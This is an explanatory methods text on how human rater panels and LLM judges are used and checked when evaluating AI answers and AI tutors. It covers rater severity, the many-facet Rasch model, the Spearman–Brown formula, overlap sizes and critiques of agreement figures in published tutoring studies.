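Training has to continue in some form during the main rating. Halfway through, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same new batch, or mix in a few answers that each person rated earlier. If a rater's standard has shifted, the team can clarify the rule and repeat the affected ratings. If the team doesn't repeat them, the Council of Europe guide suggests treating that person as two raters in the analysis, one before the correction and one after.

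### Settling disagreements

If two calculus instructors each rated all 150 answers and agreed on 86%, a third would need to adjudicate 21 answers. That workload is manageable, but the third instructor would not see the answers the first two agreed on, including any where both missed an error.

With a larger panel, the risk that a majority vote discards a correct objection depends on how hard the error is to spot. Suppose each instructor has a 40% chance of spotting a subtle error, independently of the others. At least one of five will spot it 92% of the time, but three or more will do so only 32% of the time. A majority vote would therefore record the wrong answer as correct more often than a single instructor would. If each instructor has an 80% chance, the majority catches the error 94% of the time.

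For correctness, it makes more sense to have the panel review every answer that anyone marked incorrect. The instructor who found the error can point to the line, and the others can check it. In a mixed design, the researchers should report the single-rated answers separately, because nobody has reviewed those and their error rate may differ for that reason alone.

### How a severe rater lowers scores

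Some raters are stricter than others, and training doesn't seem to change this much. The Council of Europe guide reviews research in which training made each rater more consistent but left large differences in severity between raters. Its main example is a test of written German, in which 18 trained specialists marked essays by 307 candidates on a four-level scale. For essays of the same quality, the strictest marker's average would have been more than one level below the most lenient marker's.

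When everyone rates everything, a strict rater lowers all the answers' scores equally. In a mixed design, a strict rater puts the answers they judged alone at a disadvantage. In the example below, "fully correct" scores 2, "mostly correct" 1 and "incorrect" 0.

| Rater | Average for the same 10 answers | Average for 20 other answers, rated alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.5 |
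| C | 1.2 | 1.1 |

C scored its solo answers much lower than B scored its own, but C also scored the ten shared answers an average of 0.4 points lower than B did, so strictness could explain the whole difference. If C rated most of the answers from one AI system, that system would look worse than it was. Correcting for C's strictness is only approximate, because an average gap of 0.4 over ten answers may mean only that C chose the next level down four times.

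Agreement figures can obscure how strict raters are. The two strictest markers of the German test gave the same level to 60% of the essays they shared, one of the highest figures in the group. One of them agreed with a lenient colleague on only 24% of essays. The lenient marker never gave a lower level than the strict one, so much of their disagreement came from a consistent difference in standards. Niu, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that kappa and similar coefficients describe how closely raters agree but can't be used to adjust scores.

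### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding 0.4 to all of C's ratings would be a crude correction, because an answer that C already rated "fully correct" would score 2.4 out of 2. It also assumes that the step from "incorrect" to "mostly correct" is the same size as the step from "mostly correct" to "fully correct".

The *many-facet Rasch model* avoids both problems by working with the odds of each rating. It extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. A *facet* is anything that systematically affects the rating, such as the answer, the criterion or the rater. For answer *n*, criterion *i*, rater *j* and level *k*, the equation is:

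ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

- *P*ₖ is the probability that the rater chooses level *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the level just below it.
- θₙ is the quality of the answer.
- βᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion. A high value means that few answers do well on it.
- αⱼ is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching level *k* from the level below, so the steps can differ in size.

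The natural logarithm, ln, turns the odds into units called *logits*. At 0 logits, the two levels are equally likely. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of the higher level by about 2.7.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the two steps have difficulties of −1 and 1. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds are 2.5 for "mostly correct" over "incorrect" and 0.5 for "fully correct" over "mostly correct". For a stricter rater, with a severity of 1, they are 1.5 and −0.5.

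| Rater's severity | Incorrect | Mostly correct | Fully correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 37% | 60% | 1.57 |
| 1 | 12% | 55% | 33% | 1.21 |

Strictness lowers this answer's score by 0.36 points. The same strictness would lower the score of an excellent answer, with a quality of 4, by only 0.08 points, because both raters would nearly always choose the top level. A correction that changes every score by the same amount can't account for this difference.

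Software estimates all the values together. It can then calculate a *fair score*, the score an answer would probably have received from a rater of average severity. One candidate in the German test had an average of 4.33, which rounded to the second-highest level, but a fair score of 4.84, which rounded to the highest.

Each rater can rate only some of the answers, because the software uses only the ratings that exist, but a chain of shared answers must connect all the raters. The organisers of the German test had one marker reread two essays from each of the other 17 markers' piles. Without these 34 extra readings, the markers would have split into three groups that could not be compared with each other.

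Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* explains that the model treats each rater as an independent expert with a steady personal standard. Discussion between raters violates this assumption of independence and can make the ratings look more reliable than they are. In its basic form, the model also gives each rater one severity for all criteria, so it would miss an instructor who is strict about relevance but generous about correctness. Niu and colleagues warn that adjusted scores can't be trusted if the model fits the ratings badly or the raters share too few items. And since the model compares raters only with one another, it can't detect a panel that is too lenient as a whole.

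### Two experts and 249 programming exchanges

Shin and colleagues used a version of this model in their study of a programming tutor. Two experts judged 249 exchanges on five criteria, producing 2,490 ratings. Each rating was "yes" or "no", so the equation needed no term for steps between levels. The researchers added a term for whether the student had given the tutor enough information.

The experts' severities were −0.036 and +0.036. A difference that small changes a 50% chance of "yes" by less than two percentage points. The criteria differed far more:

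| Criterion | Difficulty in logits | "Yes" from expert 1 | "Yes" from expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locates the student's mistake | 1.55 | 54% | 48% |
| Identifies the mistake | 1.52 | 53% | 51% |
| Provides relevant guidance | 0.00 | 41% | 39% |
| Suggests correct next steps | −1.49 | 83% | 87% |
| Gives accurate guidance | −1.58 | 89% | 88% |

Both the model and the plain percentages show that diagnosis was much harder for the tutor than accuracy, but their results for guidance differ. The experts said "yes" to guidance least often, and both rated every criterion for every exchange, so the model should have ranked guidance as the most difficult criterion. Instead, it ranked guidance in the middle. Either the two sets of figures come from differently coded data or one of them contains a mistake. Shin and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the tutor's main weakness, but the plain percentages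 indicate that it is guidance.

The model sets the average severity to zero, so with only two raters the values are always equal and opposite. They show how strict the experts were relative to each other, but not how strict they were overall. Two very lenient experts could have received the same −0.036 and +0.036. Each expert's single severity also hides differences between criteria, which partly cancel out. The first expert was six percentage points more generous about locating mistakes but four points stricter about next steps. Experts with similar severities can also disagree about individual exchanges, because they can say "yes" equally often but to different ones. The kappa for these two experts was low to moderate.

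The experts originally rated four of the criteria as "yes", "partial" or "no", and the researchers counted "partial" as "no". This high standard is defensible, but it gives a tutor that nearly located a mistake the same rating as one that missed it entirely. It also makes an expert who often chooses "partial" look stricter than one who rounds up to "yes". The fifth criterion, correct next steps, never had a "partial" option, so an expert with slight doubts about the next steps might have chosen "yes", while the same doubts about guidance would have led to "partial" and then "no". This may explain some of the difference in difficulty. A model with a term for each step between levels could have kept all three levels, and Shin and colleagues suggest this for future work.

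### A correction that changed a ranking

Severity matters most when researchers compare AI systems. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) reanalysed ratings OpenAI collected for news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a method that copied the first three sentences of an article. Fifteen trained raters scored them from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

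At least two people rated 371 of the summaries, and exact agreement between raters on factual accuracy was 68.5%. Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. One of the strict raters also kept to the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad summaries look more alike.

The model T5 had the highest plain average among the AI systems. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for the raters' habits, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers found that strict raters, including the one who kept to the middle of the scale, had scored the model now ranked first. They conclude that plain averages could lead developers to choose the wrong system.

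The new ranking may also be wrong. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount. It is surprising that the adjustment changed the order so much. The researchers fitted the model separately for each source after failing to estimate a version that included the source as another facet. Scores from separate fits don't automatically share a scale, because each fit may define "average severity" by a different mix of raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

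A good design can prevent much of this trouble. If each rater judges every system's answer to the same question, a strict rater lowers the scores of all the systems, and the comparison between them stays roughly fair without a statistical model. When that takes too long, researchers can at least give each rater the same number of answers from each system.

### Averaging over more raters

Adjusting for severity removes a rater's steady habits but not occasional lapses, such as overlooking a sign error. Averaging several ratings reduces the effect of these. The *Spearman–Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of *m* raters when one rater's reliability is *r*:

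*R* = *mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The formula works because averaging preserves the real differences between answers but divides the variance of the raters' independent mistakes by *m*.

| One rater | Two raters | Three raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Adding a second rater improves reliability the most, and each further rater improves it less. If one calculus instructor's ratings had a reliability of 0.5, the study's ratings would have a reliability of 0.83 for 50 answers, 0.67 for 25 and 0.50 for 75. Anyone who reuses these ratings, for instance to train or test a model, should know which answers belong to which group.

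The formula assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so averaging won't remove an error that all five instructors take from the same reference answer.

Using more raters per answer is also the wrong choice if researchers only want a system's average score. Suppose one rater's reliability is 0.5 and researchers can collect 375 ratings. With five ratings for each of 75 answers, the average has a standard error of 0.13, in units of the standard deviation of answer quality. With one rating for each of 375 answers, the standard error falls to 0.07, because the larger sample represents the students' questions better. The single ratings in the calculus study were therefore reasonable for estimating overall accuracy. A second rater is more useful than a larger sample for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to post.

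### How large the overlap should be

The right size for the shared subset depends on what the researchers want to estimate. For percent agreement between two raters, it depends on the agreement they expect and the margin of error they can accept. The table gives the approximate number of double-rated answers needed for a 95% interval.

| Expected agreement | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
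| 90% | 35 | 140 |
| 80% | 60 | 250 |
| 60% | 90 | 370 |

The number of answers that need double rating hardly depends on the size of the full set. A fixed rule such as "double-rate 20%" therefore gives too few answers in a small study and more than necessary in a very large one. For the 150 calculus answers, it would have given only 30. Xia and colleagues' 82 pieces gave a margin of about six or seven points on the two scales with the lowest agreement, and about three points or less on the other eight.

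Estimating a rater's severity requires enough answers that other raters have also scored. If the differences between two raters' scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of their average difference is 0.07 with 50 shared answers, 0.16 with ten and 0.29 with three. The calculus study's double-annotated subset could therefore add almost no information about any particular pair of raters.

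It is hardest to measure how reliably instructors catch errors when errors are rare. At the calculus model's error rate, 50 shared answers would include about six incorrect ones, which is too few. With a better model that fails on 2% of questions, they would include about one.

A more efficient way to use second ratings is to have another instructor check every answer the first called incorrect, plus a random sample of those the first approved. The second instructor shouldn't know how the first rated them. For the calculus answers, this would mean checking about 19 answers called incorrect and perhaps 30 of the other 131. One missed error among the 30 would suggest about four among all 131. Even if the second instructor found none, the true rate of missed errors could be as high as about 10%, or 13 of the 131 answers.

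## Panels that rate teaching quality and compare AI with human tutors

Disagreements about teaching, such as whether a hint gives away too much, are harder to settle than disagreements about correctness. Some panels that rate teaching still agree closely, but others hardly agree at all.

### Breaking teaching into parts

*The AI Teacher Test* (Tack and Piech, 2022), an early study of this kind, compared replies from two chatbots, Blender and GPT-3, with what a real teacher had said at the same point in a dialogue. For each pair of replies, raters chose which sounded more like a teacher, which showed more understanding of the student, and which helped the student more. The teachers did better than both chatbots, especially at helping the student.

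Google collected educators' ratings of LearnLM-Tutor, a version of its Gemini model adapted for teaching. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.359 for one set of ratings and 0.325 for another.

Other teams rated different qualities, or the same qualities under different names, which made their results hard to compare. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) merged four earlier schemes into eight questions about a tutor's reply to a student's mistake. They applied these questions to 192 maths dialogues from the MathDial and Bridge collections. Seven language models each replied to every mistake, and the human tutors' replies came from the collections. Four people with postgraduate degrees in computer science labelled the 1,596 replies, usually with "yes", "to some extent" or "no".

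The table shows how often four of the tutors received the best label. The novices' figures come from only 60 of the dialogues.

| Quality | Expert | Novice | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 76% | 43% | 94% | 94% |
| Locates the mistake | 63% | 17% | 84% | 84% |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 91% | 80% | 53% | 81% |
| Gives correct, relevant guidance | 67% | 12% | 76% | 77% |
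| Makes the next step clear | 76% | 2% | 46% | 74% |
| Fits what the student said | 79% | 50% | 90% | 92% |
| Has an encouraging tone | 92% | 90% | 38% | 16% |
| Sounds natural | 88% | 35% | 90% | 91% |

GPT-4 diagnosed mistakes well but gave away the answer almost half the time. The novices tended to write things like "this is a good try". They were as encouraging as the experts, but only one of their 60 replies made the next step clear. A single overall score would have hidden most of these differences.

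All four raters labelled the same 68 replies in a pilot, with a kappa of 0.65. In the main study, two people labelled the replies in 40 of the dialogues, with an average kappa of 0.71, and one person labelled each of the rest. Maurya and colleagues didn't require teaching experience, because the mathematics was at school level and they wanted the view of someone who might use such a tutor. That is reasonable for judging whether a reply reveals the answer, but less convincing for judging guidance, because a teacher may know that an explanation usually confuses children. Four people with similar degrees may also agree more easily than four teachers from different schools would.

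### Close agreement and almost none

In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus*, two master's students in education rated 600 answers by the open model Llama 3 and agreed closely. The model had answered 300 questions from university discussion forums, in subjects from criminal law to transport. The raters used scales from 0 to 2 to score whether each answer clears up confusion, deepens understanding of the subject, encourages more demanding thinking and helps students reflect on their own learning. For half of the answers, they used a fifth scale to score whether the answer connects students with one another.

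The intraclass correlation was 0.81 after 80 answers and 0.78 at the end. The raters gave the same score 87% of the time and were two points apart on 1.8% of items.

Their ratings also showed that the model explained the subject less well when it was given similar posts by other students. The researchers had supplied these posts for half of the answers, hoping that the model would connect the ideas in them, which it did. Without the posts, 247 of 300 answers got the top score for subject understanding, compared with 93 when the model had them. None of the five scales covers whether an answer is true, so a fluent but false answer could score well on all of them. The paper recommends a separate check on accuracy.

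In another study, two volunteers hardly agreed with each other. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a small model to write replies that would lead a simulated student to a correct answer. The volunteers, both university students, compared its replies with those of GPT-4o and a human tutor at 50 points in ten dialogues. They saw the three replies in random order, without knowing who had written them. They scored each reply from 1 to 10 for teaching quality and ranked the three by how likely each was to lead the student to a correct response.

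The correlation between the volunteers' scores was 0.15. With 150 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.30, so zero is plausible. For the rankings, Kendall's tau, a similar measure, was 0.06. If the researchers calculated it within each set of three, the volunteers put two replies in the same order about 53% of the time, when 50% would be expected by chance. Both figures are so close to zero that they hardly support Scarlatos and colleagues' conclusion that teaching quality is much easier to judge than a student's next response.

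The trained model still had the highest average score, at 8.55, compared with 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for the human tutor. These differences were statistically significant despite the low correlation. Averaging over 50 replies cancels much of the random disagreement, so even a slight preference shared by both volunteers can show up in the averages. The ratings are therefore some evidence about which tutor the volunteers liked best, but they are almost useless for identifying which replies were good. The shared preference could also have been for something unimportant, such as a familiar style.

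### Whether people agree less about teaching than about facts

Experts might be expected to agree about facts and disagree about teaching, and Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *SafeTutors*. They wrote messages from imaginary students, designed to make an AI tutor teach badly. For example, a student might ask whether *x* = 2 solves 3*x* + 5 = 20. A tutor that replies with the full solution says nothing false but leaves the student with nothing to work out.

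Before testing any tutors, the researchers had three groups check the messages. Undergraduates judged whether a message was scientifically sound and realistic. Doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether it encouraged the intended kind of bad teaching. Crowd workers with science or engineering degrees answered a simpler version of the doctoral students' question. The first kappa in each cell is for single messages and the second is for longer dialogues.

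| Raters and question | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, facts and realism | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.79 |
| Doctoral students, teaching | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.71 |
| Crowd workers, teaching | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.66 |

Average kappa was 0.81 for facts and 0.73 for teaching, and it fell to 0.68 when crowd workers replaced the doctoral students. It was about 0.04 lower for longer dialogues, perhaps because raters had to decide at which turn the problem began. Agreement was highest in maths, but the differences between subjects were too small to mean much. Only 30% of the doctoral students' messages had a second rater.

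Raters agreed less about teaching than about facts, but the drop was modest. Raters approved most messages at every stage, so the kappas correspond to roughly 98%, 94% and 92% agreement. The difference in the question asked may not explain the whole drop, because the facts stage also had different raters and fewer answer choices.

These figures measure agreement about the students' messages. Two doctoral students labelled the tutors' side, marking 900 single replies and 300 longer dialogues "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" depending on whether the tutor taught in one of the listed harmful ways. Their kappa was 0.76, slightly higher than the doctoral students' figure for the messages.

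In other panels, agreement between raters didn't depend simply on whether they were judging facts or teaching. The physicians who rated the accuracy of ChatGPT's medical answers on a six-level scale had a kappa of only 0.3. The calculus instructors agreed 92% of the time on whether an answer was correct and 90% of the time on whether it matched the student's intent, but much less often on whether it was relevant.

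Agreement between raters seems to depend more on whether they can find the quality in the text than on whether it concerns teaching or correctness. Whether a reply states the final answer is a question about teaching, but any rater can check it by reading the reply. Ratings of whether the reply would engage a student depend on which student the rater imagines. Raters usually agree on correctness because they can check a statement or a step, but they lose that advantage when they have to decide whether an answer is "nearly all correct".

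### Why agreement figures differ so much

Some of the gap between high and low figures comes from the choice of coefficient. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked tutors to rate 40 replies to students' mistakes from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Six tutors rated each reply, and the intraclass correlation was 0.81 for one half of the replies and 0.77 for the other. Those figures describe the average of six people's ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula, rearranged, gives the figure for one tutor:

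*r* = *R* / (*m* − (*m* − 1)*R*) = 0.81 / (6 − 5 × 0.81) = 0.42

It is 0.36 for the other half. Google's alphas of 0.359 and 0.325 describe individual ratings, so those educators may have agreed nearly as well as these tutors did, even though the educators' result looks poor and the tutors' looks good.

| Study | Task | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google, LearnLM-Tutor | Educators rate teaching quality | Alpha 0.359 and 0.325 |
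| Maurya and colleagues | Two people answer eight questions | Kappa 0.71 |
| *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* | Two people use scales from 0 to 2 | Intraclass correlation 0.78 |
| Scarlatos and colleagues | Two people give a score from 1 to 10 | Correlation 0.15 |
| Hazra and colleagues, tutor replies | Two people choose safe, unsafe or unsure | Kappa 0.76 |
| *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* | Five people choose the better dialogue | Kappa 0.11 to 0.25 |
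| Cho and colleagues | Six people give scores from 0 to 10 | Intraclass correlation 0.81 and 0.77, for the average |

However, the choice of coefficient can't explain the volunteers' correlation of 0.15. An ordinary correlation isn't affected by consistent differences in how strictly raters score, so a measure that included those differences would be no higher.

Raters also agree more easily when some answers are clearly better than others. The forum researchers chose Llama 3 because they wanted answers of varying quality, and the extra posts made half of those answers worse. Maurya and colleagues collected replies ranging from GPT-4's to those of Phi-3, a small model that identified the mistake only 29% of the time. Scarlatos and colleagues filtered out dialogues with poor human replies, then compared three fairly good tutors.

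The forum study's published scores allow a rough estimate of how much a narrow range of answer quality can lower agreement. The scores and the rate of disagreement imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.80, close to the reported 0.78. If the real differences between answers had half the variance and the raters disagreed just as often, the correlation would be about 0.66. It would fall to 0.15 only if the variance shrank to about a twentieth of its original value. A narrow range probably lowered the volunteers' agreement, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

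That leaves the rubric and the training, which are hard to separate because the same studies tend to put effort into both. Hazra and colleagues gave raters worked examples of safe, unsafe and borderline cases for each category, then held a practice round and a discussion. Maurya and colleagues used an interactive training document, and the forum researchers reworded their rubric after a trial. The two volunteers had six short criteria, such as "correctly pinpoints the student's mistake", but had to combine them into one score from 1 to 10.

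That overall score is the most likely cause of the disagreement. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that one volunteer may have cared most about hints and the other about encouragement. Agreement on the six separate criteria would be a good test of this. High agreement would mean that the volunteers read the replies in much the same way and only weighed the criteria differently.

### Blind comparisons with human tutors

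*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* had 35 people compare pairs of dialogues in which a human tutor and an AI tutor helped a simulated student with the same school maths problem. The raters said they had teaching experience, but the recruitment site didn't verify it. Each rater compared 30 pairs, and five people judged each of the 210 pairs. They read the first five turns and chose the better dialogue on four criteria. They could call a pair equal, but the researchers asked them to do so sparingly.

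| Criterion | AI's lead over the human tutor | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 13 points | 0.25 |
| Scaffolding (helping students solve it themselves) | 11 points | 0.17 |
| Conciseness | 11 points | 0.11 |
| Engagement | 5 points, possibly chance | 0.22 |

The lead is the percentage of votes for the AI minus the percentage for the human. Without ties, a lead of 13 points means a vote of 56.5% to 43.5%. The paper also reports that 80% of the raters preferred the AI more often than the human on empathy. That percentage can be high even when the lead is small, because a rater who chose the AI in 16 of 30 pairs counts as much as one who chose it in all 30.

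Nobody told the raters that either tutor was an AI. This limited the effect of their opinions about AI on the ratings, but differences in style could still affect them. The human tutors typed without a spellchecker, and their mistakes may have made them seem less engaging.

The researchers also randomised which dialogue appeared on the left. Some people tend to choose the left-hand option, and with random placement this habit helps both tutors equally. The habit still adds noise, which lowers agreement between raters.

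Making raters choose between two dialogues removes the effect of differences in strictness, but raters who see no difference may have to guess. Suppose two raters see the same clear winner in 20% of pairs and choose at random for the rest. They will agree on 60% of the pairs, and if each tutor wins about half the time, kappa will be 0.20. By the same calculation, the published kappas of 0.11 to 0.25 would arise if only between one in nine and one in four pairs had a clear winner.

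Raters with strong but conflicting preferences could produce the same kappas as raters who are guessing. Researchers could tell these cases apart by showing raters some of the pairs twice, since people tend to repeat a real preference more often than a guess.

None of these precautions stops a good impression on one criterion from influencing the others. Raters called the AI more concise 74% of the time when its whole dialogue was shorter, but chose the human only 40% of the time when the human's was shorter. The raters saw only the opening turns, which may account for some of this difference. But each rater's votes across the four criteria were also more alike than different raters' votes on the same criterion. Many raters may have decided which tutor they liked and then voted for it on everything.

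The ratings also depended on what the raters could see. In about half of the dialogues, the AI tutor ignored the student's attempted solution and started over because no part of it matched a stored correct solution. The raters preferred the human tutor on engagement in these dialogues and the AI tutor in the others. They hadn't seen the student's solution, so they couldn't know why the AI tutor was starting over.

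### Who the human tutors were

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, compared expert tutors, novices and seven models across 2,444 replies. All their ratings of teaching quality came from Maurya and colleagues' project and a 2025 research competition that extended it. Each reply got up to two points for identifying the student's mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. Because some mistakes are harder to address, they compared each reply's score with the average for replies to the same mistake. The experts scored above average and the larger models came close to them, while the novices and Phi-3 were far below.

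The score leaves out whether a reply reveals the answer, which was GPT-4's main weakness, and it gives partial credit for "to some extent" ratings. On the 192 dialogues in the original study, GPT-4 earned a full "yes" on these four questions 75% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the experts and 83% for Llama-3.1-405B. By that count, two of the models in the earlier table had already scored higher than the experts. Whether AI "approaches" or exceeds expert teaching therefore depends partly on how much credit a "to some extent" rating gets.

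Abdulsalam and Aroyehun also found that replies scored higher if they pressed students to check an answer or explain their reasoning, or restated what the student had said. More polite replies scored slightly lower, and length made no clear difference. These are correlations, and some are close to circular, because a reply that asks a student to check an answer already comes close to identifying the mistake.

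The word "expert" may also mislead. In the MathDial dialogues, which make up 132 of the original 192, the experts are crowd workers with teaching experience who typed messages to an AI playing a student. The blind study notes that tutors may not try as hard when they know the student can't become discouraged. MathDial also supplied the human tutors for the blind study and for Scarlatos and colleagues. These studies all find that AI does about as well as human tutors, or better, but they are partly repeating one comparison with the same group of people.

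The experts in Bridge were maths teachers who wrote down how they would have answered real pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues compared their replies with GPT-4o's, using GPT-4o itself to score them. The replies GPT-4o wrote using guidance it had extracted from examples of expert tutoring scored 0.68 points out of 10 higher than the experts' own. To check the automated scores, experienced tutors rated 40 replies without knowing their sources. The 40 came from seven sources, including novices, experts and several versions of the AI. That is about six replies per source, far too few to establish whether tutors would prefer the AI's replies to the experts'.

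### What a preference hides

Suppose a student says that the derivative of *x*² sin *x* is 2*x* cos *x*. One tutor replies that it is 2*x* sin *x*. Another explains that a product needs its own rule, which differentiates each factor in turn, and gives 2*x* sin *x* − *x*² cos *x*. Every rater might prefer the second reply, and it would then win 100% of the comparisons even though it is wrong, because the minus sign should be a plus.

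Before the blind study began, its researchers checked 30 conversations with plain GPT-4o and found problems in six, including one with a wrong answer and two that ended with nonsensical phrases. They therefore used an AI tutor with built-in checks for the main study, arguing that there is little point in comparing the softer qualities of a tutor that may give false information. The study's favourable result applies to that tutor, not to an ordinary chatbot.

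A smaller comparison with plain GPT-4o produced much the same preferences. The errors apparently did little to put raters off, perhaps because the raters saw only the opening turns and the errors came later, or because none of the four criteria covered accuracy.

A preference also depends on who the tutor is compared with. The novices in Bridge almost never told the student what to do next, so raters could easily prefer a tutor over them even if it taught poorly.

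Panels can easily collect correctness ratings as well as preferences, as the calculus study did. Researchers could then report preferences separately for pairs in which both replies are correct, and state how many pairs this excludes. Raters who strongly prefer the AI when both replies are correct are probably responding to its teaching. If the AI's lead comes mostly from pairs in which the human made a mistake, the panel has mainly measured accuracy again.

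## Automated judges checked against experts

Experts rarely have time to rate answers again for every new model or set of instructions, so many researchers use an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to rate answers in place of a person. They ask experts to rate only a sample, to check the judge's ratings.

Automated judges, like human raters, can agree with each other and all be wrong, so a sample of expert-rated answers is essential. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, screened several candidate judges without any expert ratings and concluded that the screening couldn't establish whether any of them was correct.

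### Giving a judge the rubric

An automated judge's instructions usually contain the answer to rate, some context, a description of each rating level and a fixed format for the result. Zhao and colleagues told their judge to consider only the tutor's teaching and to ignore the student's background. They then gave it the rubric as six fields to fill in. The first field records whether the student has just made a mistake, because two of the ratings apply only in that case.

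Barghorn and colleagues gave their judge the course material, the student's question, the instructor's answer and the model's answer. They required it to write out its reasoning before choosing a score. They told it to be "meticulous and critical" and that a low score was acceptable. Wording like this may make a judge stricter than a panel. On medium-difficulty questions, the judge gave lower ratings than most of the instructors, especially for relevance and completeness. However, the published instructions cover only correctness.

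### Why the experts' own agreement matters

An automated judge that agrees with an expert on 70% of answers is doing badly if two experts agree on 95%, but about as well as another expert if they agree on 70%. Disagreement may also come from the rubric. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three doctoral students answer yes-or-no questions about political texts from 14 published studies. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and most of the disagreements between models and students were over texts that also divided the students. Clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models.

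An automated judge can exceed the level of agreement between experts, which many people assume is an upper limit. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulations to show that a model can do this, especially when the human ratings are noisy. For example, suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions, but the majority is right on about 90%, because the other two usually outvote an expert who is wrong.

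| How often the judge is right | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 64% | 68% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% |

A judge no better than a single expert agrees with the expert majority 74% of the time, which makes it look better than the experts, because two experts agree with each other only 68% of the time. Even a judge that is worse than every expert can agree with the majority 68% of the time. Researchers should therefore compare the judge with individual experts, or hold out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the others.

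*DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents ask permission when they should, compared each of three annotators with the other two. When the other two agreed, the third matched them on 73.8% to 79.8% of cases. One model matched the majority of annotators on 73.4% of cases, but the cases used for the annotators' figures were probably easier, since two annotators had already agreed on them.

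### The calculus study's judge

Barghorn and colleagues report that their judge agreed with the instructors in 55.3% of cases, averaged over correctness, completeness and relevance. This is low, because rating every answer "fully correct", "complete" and "verbose but relevant" without reading it would have matched the panel's published results 75.3%, 64% and 43.3% of the time, an average of about 61%. The judge could still be more useful than such a rater, who would catch no errors, but its average agreement is not evidence that it is.

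The panel's own agreement is of little use as a comparison because the paper doesn't define it. For about half of the answers, the "majority vote" the judge had to match was probably one person's rating.

The researchers conclude that automated ratings are "reasonably dependable" for correctness, because large disagreements were rare. Of the 150 answers, the judge marked 10 (6.7%) incorrect that the instructors had rated fully correct, and marked 6 (4%) fully correct that the instructors had rated incorrect. But the instructors rated only 19 answers (12.7%) incorrect, so the judge gave its top rating to nearly a third of them. With only 19 such answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%.

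The judge's "incorrect" ratings weren't very dependable either. At most 13 of them matched the instructors' ratings, and at least 10 were for answers the instructors considered fully correct, so at most 57% were right by the panel's standard. Barghorn and colleagues suggest using automated ratings to filter out clearly unacceptable answers, but this judge would have discarded many good answers and let some of the worst through.

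The instructors may have been wrong in some of these cases, since they described the model's errors as subtle. Another instructor, not told who had given which rating, could have checked the 16 disputed answers in about an hour and a half.

It is unclear which model was the judge. The paper calls it o4-mini in the methods section and two figures, GPT-4o-mini in another figure, and GPT-4o in the limitations. O4-mini is the most likely, because the methods section cites OpenAI's announcement of it. The difference matters because o4-mini is a reasoning model and the other two aren't. In the paper's own tests, GPT-4o solved 17% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the model that answered the students solved 63%. If GPT-4o was the judge, it was much worse at this kind of mathematics than the model it was rating.

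### A judge that sees only the reference answer

Van Mullem and colleagues gave their judge the expert's reference answer and the answer to rate, but not the student's question. The judge listed the reference's main points, noted what was missing or extra, and chose a score from 0 to 5. On 100 answers, it matched an expert's score exactly 55% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. Linear-weighted kappa was 0.66.

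The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to fit the same 100 answers, so it would probably agree with the expert less on new answers. They used only one expert's scores as the standard, so there is no way to tell how closely a second expert's scores would have matched.

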